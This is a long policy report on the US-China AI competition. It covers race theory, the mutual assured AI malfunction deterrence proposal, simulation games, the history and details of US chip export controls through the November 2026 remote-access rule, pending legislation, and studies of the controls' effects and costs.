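In the late 1950s, American officials believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that they would have hundreds as early as 1959. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to this mistaken belief. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it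 was ahead. Other motives must therefore have kept the programme going, although fear of the gap may have started it.

Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. Stealing secrets helps a country that is behind. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

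These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of a large or small gap and open or secret capabilities. Nuclear weapons had no commercial market, whereas AI companies would compete for customers even if governments were not rivals. A misjudgment like the missile gap is less likely in AI where anyone can download and test the rival's model. It is more likely for unreleased models and for hardware, where estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to 14%.

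### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. The reactions to DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips are an example. Liu and Widder found that US officials took the chips as evidence of leaks in US chip restrictions that Washington had to close. A Chinese state news site described the restrictions as an attempt to strangle China's industry, and said they only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

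Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Supporters of racing to build it often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and raises the risk of catastrophe, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning.

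If leaders accept those arguments, they may prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Each country would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so distrust would become the main obstacle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. A moratorium would depend on each side being able to check what the other was doing.

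### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that threats will restrain the race better than trust. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could escalate in steps:

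1. It spies on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly degrades training, for example by tampering with data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with computer viruses and other cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centres or power plants.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every state expects rivals to sabotage its attempt to build superintelligence, none can gain by rushing, so superintelligence arrives later everywhere. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, place data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and stop chip smuggling so that only states likely to respond rationally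 to threats have large clusters. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a US congressional commission has recommended, because satellites could easily spot it and they think China would attack it rather than wait.

*Against racing to AGI* objects that sabotage could escalate into war and would slow AI development without stopping it. It adds that if a project had good enough security against spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left.

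A state would also find it hard to decide when to strike. Training a dangerous model looks much like training a commercial one, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. A frontier training run may last only about five weeks, so a state might learn of a decisive run only after it had finished. Destroying the data centre then would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

The proposal may describe the early steps of the escalation ladder better than the later ones. States already spy on each other's companies, but none has publicly threatened to bomb a data centre over the training of an AI model. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivalry is dangerous without such deterrence. They fear that officials who see losing the race as unacceptable might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk for the first atomic test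 at three in a million.

### What happens in simulations

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on its facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. The facilitators worry most that a lagging state will launch a reckless attack when its rival is about to deploy transformative AI. Such an attack would resemble the later stages of MAIM.

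Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government. When China won, the players had often also reduced the safety risks as far as possible. These results show how the players imagined a race, not how governments would behave in one. The games also weren't controlled experiments, so they can't show whether more intense rivalry caused worse outcomes.

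### Is there a finish line?

Many American politicians treat any loss of the American lead in AI as dangerous. In June 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks warned that China was eroding that lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). This fear makes most sense if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage.

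Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building AGI first than in using AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, although Alibaba and DeepSeek do talk about AGI. On this view, countries compete separately over efficiency, adoption and robots, and can come second in one without losing the others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* adds that portraying AI development as a race has made cooperation with China unacceptable to many in the American government and AI industry.

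Beijing has an interest in this view because it weakens the case for chip controls. The state-run magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), an article on whether the two powers can compete without sliding into permanent confrontation. Chinese spending fits Chan's account better than a race to AGI. But wide adoption includes adoption by the army and the police, who can gain a great deal from a model that is six months old.

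The argument that the AI race can be won depends on AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if that made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A follower with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers, so it would fall further behind. Anthropic uses the American lead in compute to argue that democracies should avoid helping China catch up, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

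AI research has begun to accelerate. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. But the lead over Chinese models has not clearly lengthened, and on hacking it was shorter in July 2026 than in most of 2025. That is some evidence against a decisive advantage so far, but the difference in ability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. If research doubles in speed, a rival that stays six months behind is missing twice as much progress as before.

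## What do the export controls forbid, and how have they changed?

US export law controls AI chips mainly by requiring sellers to get a licence from BIS, which can grant it, attach conditions or refuse. The law seldom bans a sale outright. Since October 2022 BIS has required licences for more kinds of chip, buyer and destination, usually after companies found a legal way around the previous rule. In November 2026 it began to control chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US government has also loosened the controls at times. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing system, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales to China of a chip more than six times as powerful as one it had blocked nine months earlier.

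### What makes a sale need a licence

Exports most often need a licence because of the product itself. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods with technical definitions, and the entry for AI chips covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones. A seller looks up the chip and its destination to see whether a licence is needed. Any chip that meets this threshold needs one for China, and until January 2026 BIS normally refused to grant it.

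Other requirements depend on what the buyer will do with the product. A machine that needs no licence when sold to a Chinese maker of car chips may need one if the seller has "knowledge" that it will help make advanced processors. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking.

The Entity List names buyers, including Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. A company on the list can get around it by buying through one that is not. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but the government suspended this change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

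The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods that never enter the United States. A product made abroad can need a US licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The version for AI chips applies to shipments to "any location worldwide", wording that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* introduced.

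For some companies on the Entity List, the rule also covers chips they design themselves. In October 2023 BIS added 13 entities to the list: the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. A foundry abroad needs a US licence before it can send these companies the chips it makes for them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. A similar measure in 2020 ended TSMC's work for Huawei.

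### Chips designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test of link speed, so the H800 needed a licence too. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips, BIS added a second measure:

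performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 could now need a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the TPP threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second. The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and exports to more than 40 additional countries from which chips might reach China.

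Neither measure included memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

The limits rose much further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it.

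| Chip | TPP | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | No licence needed | Normally refused | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Case by case |
| B300 | 54,000 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Normally refused |

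An exporter can get an H200 licence only if its shipments of the chip to China and Macau do not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each batch, and the buyer must have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Beijing, however, has approved few imports.

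### Memory and chipmaking equipment

BIS has also restricted what Chinese companies need to make their own chips. The October 2022 rule required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced logic or memory chips. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, and many American engineers there stopped work within days.

The rule could not stop the same factories from buying Japanese or Dutch machines that contained little American technology. American toolmakers complained that they were losing sales to competitors, and in January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. Its rules do not name China, but they make exports to friendly countries much easier.

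The Netherlands began blocking ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had been controlling itself. SMIC had bought many such machines before the controls. Chinese factories can still buy less advanced ones.

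In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei could no longer legally buy foreign HBM. The limit is again on density, in this case the memory's bandwidth divided by its area, and every type of HBM then in production exceeded it. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply the controls to South Korean makers. It also used the rule to control foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls.

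### A worldwide system that never took effect

In late 2024, Chinese companies could still get advanced chips by smuggling them through third countries or renting them there. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could import.

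Small buyers would have had an annual chip allowance, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts at 26.9 million TPP per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries could not have used it.

The rule also introduced the first US export control on AI model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, so the threshold would have missed many of the models that governments now worry about. The control would have required companies to get a licence before sending their weights to data centres in many countries, but it could not have prevented theft.

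Chip companies and several allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This created a new gap, because the rule had restated the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce that requirement. By then nobody outside the companies knew how many chips the subsidiaries had received, and the guidance did not require them to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

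### The rule of 19 November 2026

Renting remained legal because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, since no hardware or software changed hands. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it in Shanghai. The November rule narrows this exception but does not abolish it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

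BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed in government documents.

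The main provision of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier has knowledge that the data centre will give "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are arms-embargoed, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

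"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The allowance covers fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so only 222 of them fit below the threshold, which is about three full racks.

About 760 H100s are of little use for training a modern frontier model, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 years at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips. But they could train another DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, or hold about 42 copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. The threshold therefore restricts training much more than use, and an intelligence agency or hacking group could do a great deal without reaching it.

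A cloud company cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" count together if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Sites that are not networked this way count separately, but spreading chips across them makes large training runs very hard. Chinese companies would need nearly 1,400 unconnected sites, each just under the threshold, to replace the 1.03 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China rents.

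A data centre that bought chips for local companies also needs a licence once it rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. The rule covers chips built into foreign-made servers too, although US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This probably applies to Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so their operators may face legal trouble over past business too.

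Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which matters a lot to ByteDance because TikTok depends on one. BIS reasons that choosing videos or products for users does not pose the same security threat. But similar chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and someone outside the data centre can't easily tell which the chips are doing.

### Five more countries and the foundries

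To counter smuggling, a separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption does not cover renting to Chinese companies, so Oracle could import chips for American customers in Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to supply ByteDance on a large scale.

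BIS also threatened import restrictions or a worse status under US export law for countries that tolerate evasion. That gives their governments a reason to investigate suspicious shipments themselves, which few had been eager to do.

The November rule also limits how Chinese designers can have chips made abroad. After Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through a front company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries and packaging companies in January 2025 to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip. BIS (2026) describes three ways of overcoming that presumption, which relied on approved or authorised designers and packaging companies. The November rule leaves fewer ways open to designers that are based, or have parent companies, in countries to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence.

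The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, so American companies no longer face a licence requirement specific to exporting model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, without which controls on chips made in Taiwan would be much weaker.

### What a Chinese company can still do legally

A Chinese company can still rent computing power abroad up to the threshold amount, and can apply for a licence to rent more. It can use chips too weak to be covered by the controls, download open-weight models and buy older chipmaking machines. Export law barely covers its use of American chatbots, and the providers restrict that use mostly through their own terms of service.

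There may also be a gap inside the United States. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, not when Nvidia delivers one to a data centre in Virginia. The November rule therefore does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting that chip over the internet. American authorities could at least inspect the data centre, which they cannot do freely in Malaysia.

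### Who enforces the rules

BIS is small for the work it has. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million for everything from writing rules to investigating smugglers. One export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most known smuggling of AI chips passes. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case.

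The bureau gets help from prosecutors, customs officers and the FBI, and violators can face up to 20 years in prison. But most enforcement depends on sellers checking their customers and reporting honestly. The November rule adds to the bureau's work, because it must now review applications from data centres around the world, licences for five more countries and monthly reports from American companies.

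BIS can also withdraw a rule as easily as it issued one. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, and the Diffusion Rule never took effect. This is one reason members of Congress want to put some of the controls into law.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology directly, rather than through chip exports. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it as a separate bill by early December. Similar language may now become law through the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), citing Chris McGuire, report in *US House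 set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips.

The defence bill also includes three measures that began as separate bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales as a rule, so the main effect would be to stop the president from allowing them.
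- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that lawmakers had softened it, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of their chips to prevent smuggling.

The MATCH Act would affect the Netherlands most, because ASML still sells deep ultraviolet machines to China. The Dutch government joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026, but *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported that tension over the bill continued. Beijing objected in July to including the three measures in the defence bill and called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to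 global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

The bills had been in preparation for months before they gained momentum in the autumn, after revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that US officials suspect of smuggling. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his agreement as the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. When the text came out, however, neither chamber had voted on it, and the president still had to sign it.

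## Have the controls slowed rivals, and at what cost?

The controls have left China with fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have bought, and they have probably delayed its models by a few months. Nobody can measure that delay directly, because nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't help much either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls in 2022, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere.

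Whether the controls have succeeded also depends on their aim. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists several aims: keeping the American lead in advanced chips and AI, slowing China's development of competing capabilities, and slowing its efforts to build its own chip industry. A policy could achieve the first two for years while failing at the last. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible", according to *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By that standard, even a delay of a few months has some value.

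### What developers say and do

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that chip bans, not money, were his company's problem. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success, which people often cite as proof that the controls failed, to a mistake in the first rule. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a legal replacement for its newer chips. But Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses in them, and it soon had a version it could export. Former officials told CSIS that they understood the problem by December 2022, but the government didn't fix it until October 2023.

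DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the AI chip controls. DeepSeek's early models are therefore weak evidence about what a developer can do once the controls take full effect.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, gives more recent evidence. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that new US limits on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 from January to around mid-2027.

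Reuters did not name its sources, and people inside a company may prefer to blame Washington for a late product. One source also blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on safeguards that make OpenAI's and Anthropic's models harder to distil. The rental rule can hardly explain the missed November date, since it took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres until February to get a licence. The safeguards are therefore the more likely cause of the delay so far, while the rental rule matters more to the delays that people expect.

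Moonshot's actions are better evidence than its predictions. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says the company has been renting more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing power in Indonesia, according to The Information, as relayed by the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

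Moonshot's forecast is at least consistent with the delay formula given earlier. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and a developer's compute triples, losing about three-quarters of its chips would cost it six months:

ln(4.2) ÷ ln(18) ≈ 0.5 years

A company that trains mainly on rented foreign chips could plausibly lose that much. China as a whole would lose far less, about a third of its usable compute, if all foreign rentals ended.

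### What happened when the rules changed

Changes in the rules offer another test, because they alter China's supply at a known time. While Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 there, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting that CSIS cites. A year after Washington banned those chips, journalists were finding dozens of sellers of smuggled chips. Chinese companies would not have paid smugglers if they could have bought enough good chips legally, so the ban must have caused a shortage, which growing interest in AI made worse.

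The H20 ban of April 2025 was a shorter test of the controls. Nvidia said it lost about $2.5 billion of sales in the quarter that ended that month and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. The Financial Times reported in July that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the ban. That is about a tenth of the value of the lost sales. Smugglers replaced a larger share of the lost computing power, because they mostly brought in newer chips that do far more arithmetic per dollar than the H20. But some of this smuggling would have happened without the ban, since Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell those newer chips to China.

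The three-month ban was also too short to show an effect on any particular model. When it ended, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, so later sales did not reveal how much the ban had mattered.

In autumn 2026 Nvidia and its sellers themselves began to limit rentals to Chinese firms. Nvidia told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave this guidance verbally and only for new contracts, and may not have made it mandatory. By 26 November some sellers were refusing to supply smaller cloud companies that would rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan,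 2026).

Prices inside and outside China then moved in opposite directions. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 surged. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Prices would move this way if the limits pushed Chinese buyers out of the rental market and towards smugglers. But rents can also fall because new chips come into service, and a month of prices is not much evidence.

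### Studies of sanctioned companies

Economists have studied sanctioned Chinese companies in far more detail than AI developers. Most use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in restricted firms − change in similar unrestricted firms

The method uses the unrestricted firms to estimate what would have happened to the restricted firms without the restriction. It works only if nothing else caused the two groups to diverge at the same time.

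*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined the accounts of companies on the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) compared the patents of companies on the list with those of other companies that had similar patent histories. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) looked mainly at the American companies that had supplied those on the list.

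*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on civilian goods with military uses. BIS had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods from the 18 dropped categories.

| Study | Firms studied | Main effects |
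|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | Chinese firms on the Entity List, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36%, employment down 33% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List | Fewer patents, and of lower quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | US suppliers of listed Chinese firms | Revenue down 8.6%, employment down 6.6% |

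Listed firms shrink, but the list does not usually drive them out of business. Albertson and two colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found no significant effect on listed firms' solvency. They could not see whether these firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies. If many did, the 58% figure overstates the damage.

The studies disagree about how the controls affected innovation. Cao and colleagues trace most of the fall in patents to the loss of American collaborators, but Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers in which listed firms increased their research or patenting. Patent counts are a poor measure of technical progress, because a firm can file many patents without making a better product.

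Cao and colleagues found that firms lost less if they had more patents or worked in fields where China was already close to the United States. Leading AI developers and Huawei are firms of that kind. None of the four studies measures the effect of the AI chip rules, so their percentages do not translate into months of delay for an AI model.

### Do the controls make China self-reliant sooner?

Critics argue that the controls backfire by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and to do more with weak ones. The 2007 rule is the best evidence for this. Affected firms imported 89.5% less of the controlled goods from the United States and did not make up the loss by buying from other countries. They did more research instead, and the increase lasted for years.

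Their Chinese suppliers responded too, filing 361% more patents related to the controlled goods. That is an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier a year, from a base of about 0.02. When choosing the 18 products to exempt, BIS considered their military uses, how much American companies exported, and whether other countries sold them, so the choice was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They did not test whether the firms ended up with better technology.

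Evidence from the Entity List is similar. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. The listed firms also bought more from other foreign firms, such as ASML, until the Dutch government tightened its own controls.

Engineers have also adapted. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how Tencent used the H20, which was then legal to export, to power its large model Hunyuan-Large. They argue that such efficiency has eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. Many of DeepSeek's methods reduce the traffic between chips, which was necessary because the H800 has slower links. These gains are real, but American developers can also use the published methods.

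By 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, China was already planning to lead the world in chipmaking, which makes it hard to argue that the controls caused its drive for self-reliance. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips since 2022. The shift is clearest in older types of chip, where Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, though much of that growth must have come before the controls.

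The United States never restricted exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. CSIS attributes China's slower progress in chip equipment mainly to the difficulty of the technology.

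Two broader studies provide less evidence about the controls' effects than their subjects suggest. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with those in 38 million research papers to estimate how much Chinese inventions depend on American science, which is different from depending on American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how often programmers copied AI projects on the website GitHub around four US policy changes. It infers their region from the time of day, and any rise is hard to attribute to the controls because worldwide interest in AI rose suddenly after ChatGPT.

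The controls have probably sped up China's chip industry somewhat. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Tao reports that Chinese analysts also expect that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips. Beijing has contributed too by limiting imports of the H200, perhaps partly because of its earlier experience of American bans.

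For now, the extra chips China makes because of the controls do not make up for the imports it has lost. In the year to October 2023, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, about a fifth of its revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2026 would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. Even if Huawei would have made none of this year's chips without the controls, China would still have far fewer chips than it would have had with imports. The argument that the controls backfire is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese chipmakers may have solved their problems with memory and lithography.

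### What the controls have cost

American suppliers lost sales to listed firms, and Crosignani and colleagues found that they also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the lost business. After each listing, their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of about $857 million per company and $130 billion in total.

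Those figures come from listings up to 2022. Since then, the AI boom has brought Nvidia so many other customers that its market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, even though it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use. Companies that make older chips or factory equipment have had no comparable boom to offset lost Chinese sales.

The larger fear is that lost sales will leave American companies with less money for research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calculates that China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022 and that American firms had 53.4% of the Chinese market, so their sales to China made up about 17% of world chip sales. In the worst case, lower revenue would lead to less research, weaker products and still lower revenue. The affected suppliers have kept their capital spending steady, so there is little sign of this so far. ITIF's *Decoupling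 Risks* (2025) models the damage from American chipmakers losing the entire Chinese market, but Washington's restrictions have not gone nearly that far.

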